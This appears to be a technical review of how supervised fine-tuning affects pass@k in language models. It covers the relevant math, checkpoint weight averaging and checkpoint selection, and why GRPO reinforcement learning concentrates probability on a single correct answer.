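# Averaging weights and choosing checkpoints to preserve pass@k after supervised fine-tuning

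## Background: fine-tuning, pass@k and weight averaging

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a language model already trained on a very large body of text and trains it to imitate a much smaller set of example answers. On mathematics and programming problems, this usually raises the chance that a single answer is correct, but often lowers the chance that at least one of many answers is correct. That loss matters because the next stage, reinforcement learning, trains the model on answers it writes itself. To limit the loss, researchers have tried averaging the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from early and late in fine-tuning. They have also tried stopping fine-tuning at a point chosen by how many problems the model can still solve in many attempts.

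### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples the next token from those probabilities. Pretraining sets the model's weights by training it to predict the next token in web text, code and other documents, which produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this next-token training on prompts paired with example answers. For reasoning tasks, the answers contain worked steps and commonly come from a stronger model, as *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik et al., 2025) describes.

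In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a set of problems. A program checks each answer, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or running tests on code, and training makes the passing answers more likely. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, Verma (2026) uses the shorthand that SFT teaches form and this kind of reinforcement learning teaches judgment. Some developers add a stage of preference tuning between SFT and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an openly documented training pipeline, reports that reinforcement learning gave its 7-billion-parameter model better overall results after preference tuning than directly after SFT. Kang and colleagues consider preference tuning optional.

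The software company JetBrains trained its coding model, Mellum 2, in two stages, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). It ran SFT for three epochs, or passes over the training set, and then began reinforcement learning from the resulting model. A variant that answers without first writing out its reasoning scored 29.9 percent after SFT and 41.7 percent after reinforcement learning on 60 problems from the AIME, a US school mathematics competition.

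Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during a training run. Reinforcement learning could start from any SFT checkpoint. Kang and colleagues report that companies often give SFT and reinforcement learning to separate teams with separate targets, assuming that the model with the best score after SFT will also be the best after reinforcement learning.

### pass@1 and pass@k

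That score is normally pass@1, the probability that one sampled answer is correct, averaged over a set of problems. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independently sampled answers is correct, again averaged over problems. Suppose the model solves a given problem with probability ρ. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − ρ)^k, so for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k.

If a model has probability ρ = 0.05 of solving a problem on each independent attempt, pass@1 is 0.05, pass@8 is 0.34 and pass@64 is 0.96.

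This formula is applied to each problem before averaging, so models with the same pass@1 can differ in pass@k. For example, one model might solve every problem with probability 0.05 on each attempt, while another always solves 5 percent of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.05, but at k = 64 the first reaches 0.96 and the second stays at 0.05. Coverage is how much probability a model keeps on good answers across problems, and in practice researchers measure it by pass@k at large k.

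Since nobody knows ρ, pass@k has to come from samples. Drawing exactly k answers and looking for a correct one gives a fair estimate but a noisy one. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed a steadier method when they tested Codex, an early OpenAI programming model. Draw n answers, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

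1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all k-answer subsets that contain no correct answer. Take n = 4, c = 1 and k = 2. Four answers form six pairs, three of those pairs miss the correct answer, and the estimate is 0.5. A tempting shortcut puts the observed success rate of 1/4 straight into the formula for ρ, which gives 1 − 0.75² = 0.44. Chen and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased and show that the shortcut comes out too low.

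*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025), the paper that applied checkpoint averaging to this problem, still uses the shortcut, with 100 answers per problem. For a problem with ρ = 0.05, the shortcut gives an average pass@32 of about 0.76, while the true value is 0.81. It has no error on problems that a model always or never solves, so if anything it should understate the advantage of a model that solves many problems only occasionally.

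Pass@k also depends on temperature, a sampling setting that controls how evenly the draws spread over likely and unlikely tokens. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so a comparison between two checkpoints can change with the temperature.

### Why success among many samples matters

A developer can sample many answers from a trained model and keep one that passes a check, the one most samples agree on, or the one a separate scoring model ranks highest. pass@k is the upper limit on the accuracy of all these methods, because none can select a correct answer that was never sampled. How close accuracy comes to this limit depends on the selection method. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a version of Codex further fine-tuned on correct standalone functions, on 164 programming problems. It solved 37.7 percent with one sample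 per problem. With 100 samples per problem, at least one sample passed the unit tests for 77.5 percent of the problems, while choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability under the model solved 44.5 percent.

Reinforcement learning also depends on the correct answers in a sample. A common method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. In each GRPO step, the current model writes a group of answers to every problem in a batch. The group size was 64 in the original work and 16 for Mellum 2. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned scoring model to give each answer a reward, whereas reinforcement learning with checked answers typically gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The trainer then adjusts the weights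 slightly so that the tokens of above-average answers become more probable and the tokens of below-average answers become less probable. The updated model writes new answers for the next step.

In a group of eight answers with one right, the right answer has an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent and give their probability as ρ^G + (1 − ρ)^G, where ρ is the probability that an answer is right and G is the group size. At ρ = 0.05 and G = 8 that is 0.66, so about two thirds of visits to such a problem produce no update. Over the 215,608 problems of Big-Math, a dataset with measured solve rates, they put the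 share of silent groups at 44 percent for groups of eight.

The chance that a group contains at least one correct answer is pass@k with k equal to the group size, which ties the measure directly to the training method. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, discards groups that give no training signal and samples more problems until the batch is full of usable ones. Mellum 2's developers used an approximate version of this step, which cannot supply correct answers to problems where the model writes none.

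Kang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning of this kind as compressing pass@k into pass@1. On that view, the gap between the two, called the headroom, is how much reinforcement learning can raise pass@1. This is a simplification, because a finite sample can miss problems that the model sometimes solves. A problem with a success probability of ρ = 0.01 per attempt yields no success in 64 attempts about half the time, but the model may get more attempts at it during a long training run, perhaps after training on other problems has raised ρ.

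### Validation loss and token entropy

Measuring pass@k at large k requires generating tens or hundreds of complete answers per problem. Validation loss takes much less compute because it requires no sampling or answer checking. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each next token in held-out example answers, averaged over tokens. The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the example answers, but many problems have several correct solutions, and a model can write a correct one that looks nothing like the example.

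A traditional rule is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares this rule with others for choosing a checkpoint from a completed run, including the simplest, which is to keep the last one. The checkpoint with the lowest loss can be a poor choice even for pass@1. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a study of fine-tuning for question-answering agents, selecting by validation loss would have lowered pass@1 on held-out questions by 2.1 to 6.7 points.

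Token entropy describes how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. If p_j is the probability of the j-th token in the vocabulary at position t, the entropy there is

H_t = −Σ p_j log p_j,

the form in which *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) defines it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that is certain of the next token has an entropy of 0, an even split between two tokens gives 0.69 nats, and a split of 0.9 to 0.1 gives 0.33. When entropy is very low throughout an answer, repeated samples come out nearly identical. High entropy is no guarantee of coverage, however, because it can come from many wordings of one mistaken approach.

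### Averaging weights

The averaging remedy uses a single formula:

w = δ·w_early + (1 − δ)·w_late.

Here w_early and w_late are two checkpoints from the same line of training, and δ lies between 0 and 1. The formula averages each weight separately, so an early value of 0.20 and a late value of 0.40 give 0.30 at δ = 0.5. It returns the late checkpoint at δ = 0 and the early one at δ = 1. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than either checkpoint. The early checkpoint, or anchor, can be the base model, but Dang and colleagues mostly use the SFT checkpoint after one epoch.

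This interpolation is called WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning) and comes from image recognition. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) applied it to CLIP, a model that can sort images into categories it knows only by their names. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, can lower its accuracy on other kinds of images. In one earlier result that they cite, training only a final classification layer raised accuracy on ImageNet from 76.2 to 85.4 percent but lowered average accuracy on five related test sets (sketches, artistic renditions and the like) from 73.3 to 71.8 percent. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights beat previous methods by 4 to 6 percentage points on the five related test sets and improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. Their mixing coefficient α multiplies the fine-tuned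 weights, so it equals 1 − δ, and they recommend α = 0.5 when there is no better information.

The success of weight averaging is somewhat surprising, because a neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights, and the average of two unrelated networks typically performs no better than a randomly initialised one. But the original and fine-tuned CLIP models share most of their training, and Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high all along the straight line between their weights. They left the exact shape of this accuracy landscape as an open problem. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise attributes successful merging to a shared training path.

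Developers often fine-tune the same pretrained weights many times with different settings, keep the run that does best on validation data and discard the others. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) averages the weights of these runs instead. A uniform soup gives every run equal weight. A greedy soup considers the runs in order of validation accuracy, best first, and adds each one only if the averaged model does not get worse. With 72 fine-tuned CLIP models, the best single run scored 80.4 percent on ImageNet, the uniform soup 80.0 and the greedy soup 81.0. Soups aim for a better final model, whereas WiSE-FT averages earlier and later weights from a single line of training to recover an ability that the later training weakened.

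Language model developers now average weights too, mostly for reasons unrelated to coverage and with mixed results. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA chose a merge of pretraining checkpoints as the base model for further training. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tested 22 merges but kept the single checkpoint already selected. *Limite 1B* (2026) averaged three short runs of a small model, with the stated aim of improving it without collapsing the diversity of its output. The average beat each run on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but that score uses one greedy answer per problem, so it does not measure whether the diversity survived.

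Researchers have also begun to use coverage to decide when to stop fine-tuning. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) uses pass@k and answer length together to choose which SFT checkpoint to train further with reinforcement learning. Most of the evidence on weight averaging and checkpoint selection comes from open models of 0.5 to 30 billion parameters on mathematics and code. It bears on whether averaging early and late weights restores the coverage lost in fine-tuning, and whether coverage should replace validation loss in deciding when to stop.

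## How pass@k changes over a fine-tuning run

Researchers can measure how fine-tuning affects coverage by sampling many answers from successive checkpoints and comparing pass@1 with pass@k. In most published runs, pass@1 rises for nearly all of training. At larger k, pass@k falls in some runs, levels off in others and occasionally keeps rising. All the figures below describe models before any reinforcement learning.

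### Runs in which pass@k fell

The first report came from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021). Their paper, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems with written solutions. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on the 7,500 training problems for 100 epochs. They tested it with one guess at temperature 0 and with 100 guesses at temperature 0.7, the best temperature for each. Accuracy with one guess improved almost throughout, even though the loss on the test solutions soon began to rise. The share of problems solved within 100 guesses peaked in the first few epochs and then fell.

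Cobbe and colleagues thought this was to be expected, because a model trained repeatedly on the same solutions becomes overconfident, and its samples then cover too few of the possible solutions. They needed varied samples to train a verifier, a second model that classifies solutions as right or wrong, so they stopped fine-tuning the first model after two epochs, in effect choosing a checkpoint by its coverage.

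Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, measured the decline. (The Codex paper is by a different Chen.) They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset and tested it on 500 others. The model had to give the final answer directly, with no working.

| Epoch | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
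| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

pass@16 peaked at the second epoch, while pass@256 and pass@4K were already falling by then. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model behaved in much the same way, with pass@256 going from 68.8 to 44.2 percent.

The 8-billion-parameter model's pass@4K on the 2024 AIME fell from 80.5 to 35.8 percent. Part of that drop probably reflects fewer lucky guesses rather than lost skill. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 4,000 random guesses would include the right one about 98 percent of the time. When a model answers without writing out its reasoning, a high pass@k at very large k may therefore show only that its guesses are widely spread.

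Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence. On any single problem, pass@k rises with pass@1, so one can fall while the other rises only when they are averaged over several problems. If the model is unsure of an answer and gets one guess, it does best to put all its probability on the most likely candidate. With many guesses, it does better to spread the probability over several candidates. The paper proves bounds showing that the ideal confidence in the top answer drops as the number of guesses grows. The standard training loss, however, keeps falling as the model puts more probability on the training answers, no matter how confident the model already is.

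To check this, they recorded the probability the model gave its greedy answer to each test problem (the answer it writes by always choosing the likeliest next token). That probability rose from epoch to epoch, and by the end only a small portion of the high-probability answers were correct. When a wrong answer has high probability, drawing more samples mostly repeats the mistake.

They also tested which training problems lower pass@256. At two points in the first epoch, they computed how a small training step on unseen problems of each difficulty level would change pass@256 on the test set. At 11 percent of the way through the epoch, a step on problems of any level would have raised it. At 86 percent, a step on the second-easiest problems would no longer have raised it, and a step on the easiest would have lowered it.

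Dang and colleagues found a similar split in two smaller models that write out their reasoning, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B. They trained each for 10 epochs on 30,000 examples from MetaMath, which rewords GSM8K and MATH problems, and sampled 100 answers per test problem at temperature 0.8. Pass@1 kept improving, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier.

The paper shows most of this change only as curves, but two of its tables allow a rough estimate of the drop. With plain sampling at the best temperature found, the best Qwen checkpoint reached a pass@8 of 0.760 and the last one 0.737. The main text gives matching values for Gemma, so it is uncertain which model these are from. The loss of 0.023 is modest, but it was measured with only 8 samples per problem.

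The same team measured how varied Gemma's samples were on the GSM8K test problems, in three ways:

- the share of distinct final answers;
- the share of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, which a program extracted from the working;
- how similar the answers were in meaning, computed from numerical representations of the text.

Diversity declined on all three measures as training went on. A model can settle on one answer and still reach it by many routes, but the declines in the second and third measures show that Gemma was also converging on a single line of reasoning. A drop in the first measure hurts pass@k when the model's one answer is wrong, but not when the model has learned to solve the problem every time. Dang and colleagues link the decline to success rates that drift towards 0 on some problems and 1 on others.

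*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, a 2025 ICLR abstract, describes the same pattern and also proposes interpolating weights to remedy it. It overlaps so heavily with Dang and colleagues' paper that the two are best counted as one piece of evidence.

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a third case, in which they repeated the training data far more than Dang and colleagues did. They fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 100,000 mathematics examples at a constant learning rate. They compared checkpoints they call under-trained, moderately trained (2 epochs) and over-trained (32 epochs), but do not give the training length of the first. On MATH-500, pass@1 was 9.7, 15.2 and 15.8 percent respectively, and pass@k was higher by 13.7, 15.3 and 11.2 points. So pass@k rose from 23.4 to 30.5 percent, then fell to 27.0 percent.

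The drop of 3.5 points is small and could partly be noise, because with 500 problems each pass@k figure has a standard error of about 2 points. k also appears to be only 4 here. The gap, which is the headroom for reinforcement learning, narrows, and this fits with the smaller improvement that Liu and colleagues later got from the over-trained checkpoint.

### Runs in which it did not

When Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with worked solutions instead of direct answers, the decline almost vanished. Pass@64 rose from 51.2 percent after one epoch to 61.7 after three, then dipped to 60.9 after five, a drop within the measurement error. Pass@16 rose from 30.2 to 40.9 percent over five epochs of worked solutions, whereas it had fallen from 30.0 to 22.9 percent over four epochs of direct answers. The model's confidence in its most likely answer grew in both experiments, but much less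 with worked solutions. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment with worked solutions used batches twice as large and so made half as many updates per epoch.

Dang and colleagues report an exception to their result. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 5 epochs on OpenThoughts-114k, a set of mathematics, science and coding questions with long answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They tested it on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, with 40 samples per problem. During training, pass@1 rose steadily, while growth in pass@16 and pass@32 slowed early but neither fell. The share of distinct answers still shrank. With only 30 problems, this test could easily miss a small decline, but it rules out anything like the collapse in the direct-answer experiment.

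The clearest contrary results come from programming. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 coding problems. They tested the model after five different amounts of training on 40 problems from HumanEval+, a set of short Python tasks, with 128 samples per problem at temperature 1.0. The table shows averages over three full runs with different random seeds. Its entropy column gives entropy only at the point where the answer begins.

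| SFT epochs | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@64 | Token entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.151 | 0.663 | 0.932 | 0.227 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.660 | 0.901 | 0.163 |
| 2.9 | 0.159 | 0.655 | 0.907 | 0.156 |
| 3.8 | 0.173 | 0.675 | 0.902 | 0.171 |
| 5.8 | 0.187 | 0.700 | 0.897 | 0.120 |

pass@10 ended higher than it began. pass@64 slipped by 3.5 points, nearly all of it between the first two checkpoints, and on 40 problems that amounts to between one and two problems. Entropy nearly halved over the same span. A reader who knew only these pass@k figures would see little reason to stop early, yet the deeper checkpoints did worse in the reinforcement learning that followed.

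With the same recipe, pass@10 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B changed even less, from 0.838 after one epoch to 0.854 after 5.8. Aphale and Liu continued a single run to 9.6 epochs, and it ended at 0.841. They don't report pass@64 for this model.

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found that repeating the training examples many times can raise pass@k substantially. They trained several models on long worked solutions and kept the number of weight updates at 51,200, so a run could train for one epoch on 51,200 examples or 32 epochs on 1,600. They averaged results over two years of the AIME, with 16 samples per problem, and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, with 4 samples per problem. For Olmo3-7B, going from 1 epoch to 32 raised average accuracy from 17.2 to 38.8 percent and pass@k from 40.1 to 73.7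 percent. At 128 epochs, pass@k was still 71.5 percent.

These are separate runs with different amounts of data, so they do not trace a single model through training. Much of the gain also came from the model learning to finish its answers. Only 24 percent of answers ended before the length limit after one epoch, and 89 percent did after 32 epochs. An unfinished answer cannot be correct. On GPQA, which has four options per question, at least one of four random guesses is correct 68 percent of the time, so a model will gain a good deal just by learning to finish.

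Qwen3-8B, another model in the same study, looks more like the earlier cases. Its pass@k was 70.9 percent with 16 epochs and 61.6 percent with 32, while its average accuracy changed little, from 37.6 to 36.2 percent.

### What separates the cases

The curves suggest that fine-tuning affects pass@k in two ways. It teaches the model the format, the method and when to stop, which makes more answers usable and raises pass@k. It also makes the samples more alike, which lowers pass@k on problems where the model is usually wrong. Whether a curve rises or falls depends on which effect is larger over the part of the run that was measured. Liu and colleagues observed both phases because they included an under-trained checkpoint. Chen and colleagues' direct-answer results begin after a full epoch, when most of the first effect may already have occurred.

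The measured effect of fine-tuning depends heavily on k. In the direct-answer runs, measuring only up to k = 16 would have put the peak at the second epoch, and measuring only pass@1 would have shown no problem. Aphale and Liu's Qwen runs show a weaker version of the same pattern, with pass@10 up and pass@64 slightly down. The DeepSeek-Coder result is flat but stops at k = 10, so it doesn't rule out a decline at larger k.

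Temperature could explain part of the difference too. As a model sharpens, its samples at a fixed temperature vary less, so raising the temperature for later checkpoints might remove some of a measured decline. The runs in which pass@k fell mostly used temperatures between 0.6 and 0.8, while Aphale and Liu sampled at 1.0. Dang and colleagues' tables suggest that tuning the temperature does not remove the decline, because pass@8 was still lower at the last checkpoint after a search between 0.8 and 1.8. They also found that high temperatures made the average answer worse. Nobody has rerun Aphale and Liu's checkpoints at a lower temperature to see whether pass@k falls.

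Cobbe and colleagues attributed the decline in pass@k to repeated training on the same examples. This fits several of the cases, but the number of epochs does not separate the runs that gained from those that lost. Llama-3-8B lost coverage in its second pass over 12,000 direct answers, while Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gained on pass@10 over nearly six passes through 5,000 problems, and Olmo3-7B gained from 32 passes through 1,600. The effect of an epoch depends on the learning rate, batch size and answer length. Aphale and Liu also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the full model, and this may have kept their models closer to where they started.

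Model size seems to have little effect on how much coverage is lost, at least in the one direct comparison, where the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models lost a similar amount under the same training. Across studies, the models with clear declines are often smaller than those without, but they also differ in data, task and sampling, so this is weak evidence that size matters.

The task and the variety of the training data may matter more. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two lines of models trained in the same three stages. On average over 15 tasks, SFT removed 62 percent of the base model's diversity in one line and 38 percent in the other. The first line was trained on answers from only two stronger models, which the paper suggests made its training data more uniform. But the second line started SFT from the first line's fine-tuned weights, so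 it regained some of the diversity that the first line's SFT had removed, and the two percentages do not isolate the effect of the data.

Within the first line, diversity fell most on easy tasks. The model kept 36 percent of its original diversity on GSM8K, where it was right 92 percent of the time, and 54 percent on geometry problems from MATH, where it was right half the time. A large loss of diversity on problems the model already solves lowers pass@k only slightly, which is one reason to be careful about treating diversity scores as a measure of coverage.

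### What the curves cannot show about cause

A model's accuracy, confidence, format, answer length and distance from the original weights all change together during a run, so a curve in which pass@k and diversity both fall cannot show that one caused the other. Several of these runs also count against any simple link between the two. In the OpenThoughts run, distinct answers became rarer while pass@k was still rising. In Liu and colleagues' results, token entropy dropped from 0.281 to 0.184 as pass@k rose, then to 0.024 as pass@k fell.

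Better evidence comes from experiments that change one part of the training. Chen and colleagues replaced the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the training answer, with

−log(1 − (1 − p)^N).

The new loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that the answer turns up at least once in N samples. If p is the chance that a single sample gives the answer, the new loss produces nearly the same updates as the old one when p is very small, but its updates fade to almost nothing once p passes about 1/N. Training therefore does little to make the model more certain of an answer that N samples would probably include.

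In the direct-answer setting, this kept the model's confidence much lower and raised pass@k at large k, but lowered pass@1. With worked solutions and N = 64, an approximate version had a pass@64 of 64.3 percent and a pass@1 of 7.8 percent after five epochs, compared with 60.9 and 9.9 percent for the standard loss. These results support the overconfidence account, but the approximate version also skips training problems that the model already solves more than a tenth of the time, so it changes the mix of data as well as the model's confidence.

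In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on tic-tac-toe and three variants, games small enough for a program to work out every best move. They used two training sets with the same positions and the same number of examples, but one showed a single best move for each position and the other showed every best move. When trained on single moves, the model often lost much of its variety in the early epochs, before it had become accurate. Its moves also became less varied than its accuracy required, since a player can choose among equally good moves without playing worse.

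Training on all the best moves preserved part of that variety. Models that reasoned before moving had similar accuracy with this training on positions from the training set, but models that moved at once were often less accurate with it. Sha and colleagues conclude that imitating one answer per prompt is a source of the collapse. SFT data for mathematics also often gives one solution to a problem that allows several. However, a mathematical solution is far longer than a tic-tac-toe move, and the researchers measured the variety of moves, not pass@k.

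## The mathematics of falling pass@k and of learning from few distinct answers

Pass@k at large k depends mostly on the problems where the success rate ρ is close to 0, so a model can improve its pass@1 and still do worse with many samples. The same arithmetic determines how many groups of answers GRPO can learn from.

### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

Suppose model A solves each problem in a set with probability 0.5 per attempt. Model B solves 60 percent of the problems with probability 0.9 per attempt and never solves the other 40 percent.

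| k | pass@k of A | pass@k of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.540 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.594 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.600 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.600 |

Suppose fine-tuning turns A into B. On 60 percent of the problems, ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. This raises pass@1 by 0.24 but pass@8 by only 0.002, because eight attempts at ρ = 0.5 already almost always included a right answer. On the remaining problems, ρ falls from 0.5 to 0, which lowers pass@1 by 0.20 and pass@8 by 0.40.

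A small change in ρ on one problem changes that problem's pass@k by k(1 − ρ)^(k−1) times as much. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, treat this factor as the problem's weight in pass@k. At k = 1 the weight is 1 for every problem. At k = 8 it is 5.6 for a problem with ρ = 0.05, 0.06 for one with ρ = 0.5, and less than a millionth for one with ρ = 0.9. A small drop in ρ on the first of these problems can therefore cancel a gain about 90 times as large on the second.

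Because 1 − (1 − ρ)^k is concave in ρ, uneven success across problems can only lower pass@k for a given pass@1. Barakat and colleagues note that pass@k is at most 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k. Model A reaches this ceiling because all its success rates are equal. For B at k = 8, the ceiling is 0.998 but the true value is 0.600, so the ceiling is a poor predictor.

### A bound from the mean and variance of the error rate

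Dang and colleagues derive a lower ceiling that also uses the variance of the success rate across problems. Write e = 1 − ρ for the error rate on a problem and E for the average over problems. Then

pass@k = 1 − E[e^k].

Since e^k = (e²)^(k/2), and x^(k/2) is a convex function of x when k is at least 2, Jensen's inequality applies: the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. So

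E[e^k] ≥ (E[e²])^(k/2).

The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, E[e²] = (E[e])² + Var(e), and e has the same variance as ρ. Putting these together gives

pass@k ≤ 1 − ((E[e])² + Var(ρ))^(k/2).

Dang and colleagues call the mean error the bias, and describe fine-tuning as lowering the bias while raising the variance. When the variance grows fast enough, the upper bound on pass@k falls even though pass@1 rises.

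For model B, the squared mean error is 0.46² ≈ 0.212 and the variance is 0.194, which sum to 0.406. At k = 8 the bound is 1 − 0.406⁴, or about 0.97, while the true value is 0.60. At k = 2 the bound is 0.594, which equals the true value. The bound is exact at k = 2 for any set of problems because the derivation then uses no inequality. For larger k it is exact only when every problem has the same error rate, as with model A. At k = 1 the inequality reverses and the bound fails.

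The bound is loosest for the kind of split that matters most here. If the model never solves a share h of the problems and always solves the rest, true pass@k is 1 − h for every k, but the bound is 1 − h^(k/2), which approaches 1 as k grows.

Mean and variance also leave pass@k largely undetermined. For example, a model C could always solve 48 percent of the problems and solve each of the other 52 percent with probability 0.117 per attempt. Its mean and variance would be almost exactly the same as B's, but its pass@8 would be 0.81 instead of 0.60, and its pass@64 would be above 0.999. At large k, pass@k depends mainly on the share of problems with ρ at or very near 0, which the variance captures only roughly.

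So Dang and colleagues go too far when they write that the increase in variance directly explains the drop in pass@k. Pass@k can rise even while its upper bound falls. Their histograms of error rates are better evidence. For Gemma-2-2B on the GSM8K test problems, longer fine-tuning lowered the mean error and left the model nearly always failing or nearly always succeeding on more problems. But 100 samples per problem are too few to reliably separate problems the model cannot solve from those it occasionally solves.

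The variance in the bound also differs from the diversity of a model's samples. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, its success rate on each problem must be close to 0 or 1, and the variance across problems will be high. But high variance doesn't imply that the samples are alike, since a test of very easy and very hard problems also produces high variance for a model with varied samples.

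### A linear classifier that becomes too certain

Why would training push success rates to the two ends? Dang and colleagues illustrate one cause with a model far simpler than a language model. A linear classifier sorts points x into two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. It computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, ⟨w, x⟩, and picks class 1 with probability σ(⟨w, x⟩), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The probability of picking the right class is therefore

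ρ = σ(y⟨w, x⟩).

Training minimises −log ρ over the training points. Each point in the experiment has 1,000 coordinates, which makes it easy to find weights that put every training point on the correct side. Once training has found such weights, y⟨w, x⟩ is positive for every training point, and multiplying w by any number above 1 lowers the loss on all of them. Gradient descent therefore keeps enlarging the weights without limit.

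On new points, larger weights make the classifier more confident, both when it is right and when it is wrong. Suppose it is on the correct side for 80 percent of the test points, and y⟨w, x⟩ is 1 for those and −1 for the others. Its success rates are then 0.73 on the first group and 0.27 on the second. If the weights grow fivefold, the rates become 0.993 and 0.007. Pass@1 rises from 0.64 to 0.80 and pass@8 falls from 0.98 to 0.81, although the boundary between the classes has not moved. The experiment, with 400 test points, showed the same pattern: success rates moved towards 0 or 1, pass@1 kept improving and pass@k fell.

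This is the simplest version of the overconfidence explanation for the direct-answer runs, but it cannot fully explain the results in language models. In the linear classifier, sampling at temperature T divides ⟨w, x⟩ by T, so a temperature of 5 would exactly undo a fivefold growth in the weights and restore pass@8. Searching over temperatures did not restore pass@8 in the fine-tuned models. A language model applies temperature to each token separately, which does not restore the earlier probabilities of whole answers, and fine-tuning changes which answers are most probable as well as how probable they are.

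### Reinforcement learning with several equally good answers

Fine-tuning can also leave a model with few distinct ways of reaching a right answer. To study what reinforcement learning then does, Dang and colleagues use a bandit, a standard toy problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. In theirs, K good arms pay 1 and a single bad arm pays 0. The good arms stand for different successful strategies on one problem. The learner picks arm i with probability

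p_i = e^(θ_i) / Σ_j e^(θ_j),

and training adjusts the parameters θ. This set of probabilities is the learner's policy.

They consider GRPO and REINFORCE, an older and simpler method that samples one arm at a time and makes it more probable in proportion to its reward. Their first theorem is that both methods end with all the probability on a single good arm if the steps are small enough and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

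The reward does not favor this outcome. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that any policy giving only right answers earns the maximum reward, whether it uses one answer or spreads its probability over all of them. The concentration arises because training samples its data from the current policy. In a GRPO group that contains both right and wrong answers, all the right answers have the same advantage. A correct strategy that appears three times in the group is therefore reinforced three times as much as one that appears once, and on average strategies appear in proportion to their current probability. The more probable strategy widens its lead and appears even more often in later groups.

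Lochab and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with three correct tokens among many. When one correct token started out more probable, GRPO moved nearly all the probability to it. When all tokens started out equally probable, chance differences in the samples determined which correct token came to dominate. They also describe a point after which a strategy is unlikely to recover. With groups of eight samples, a strategy with probability 0.01 appears in only 7.7 percent of groups, and its probability falls whenever it is absent and other strategies gain probability.

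Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, remove the sampling noise altogether and follow the average update in continuous time. For any two answers i and j,

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j,

where a_i is the reward of answer i minus the policy's current average reward. If both answers are right, a_i and a_j are equal, and the ratio moves in favour of whichever is already more probable.

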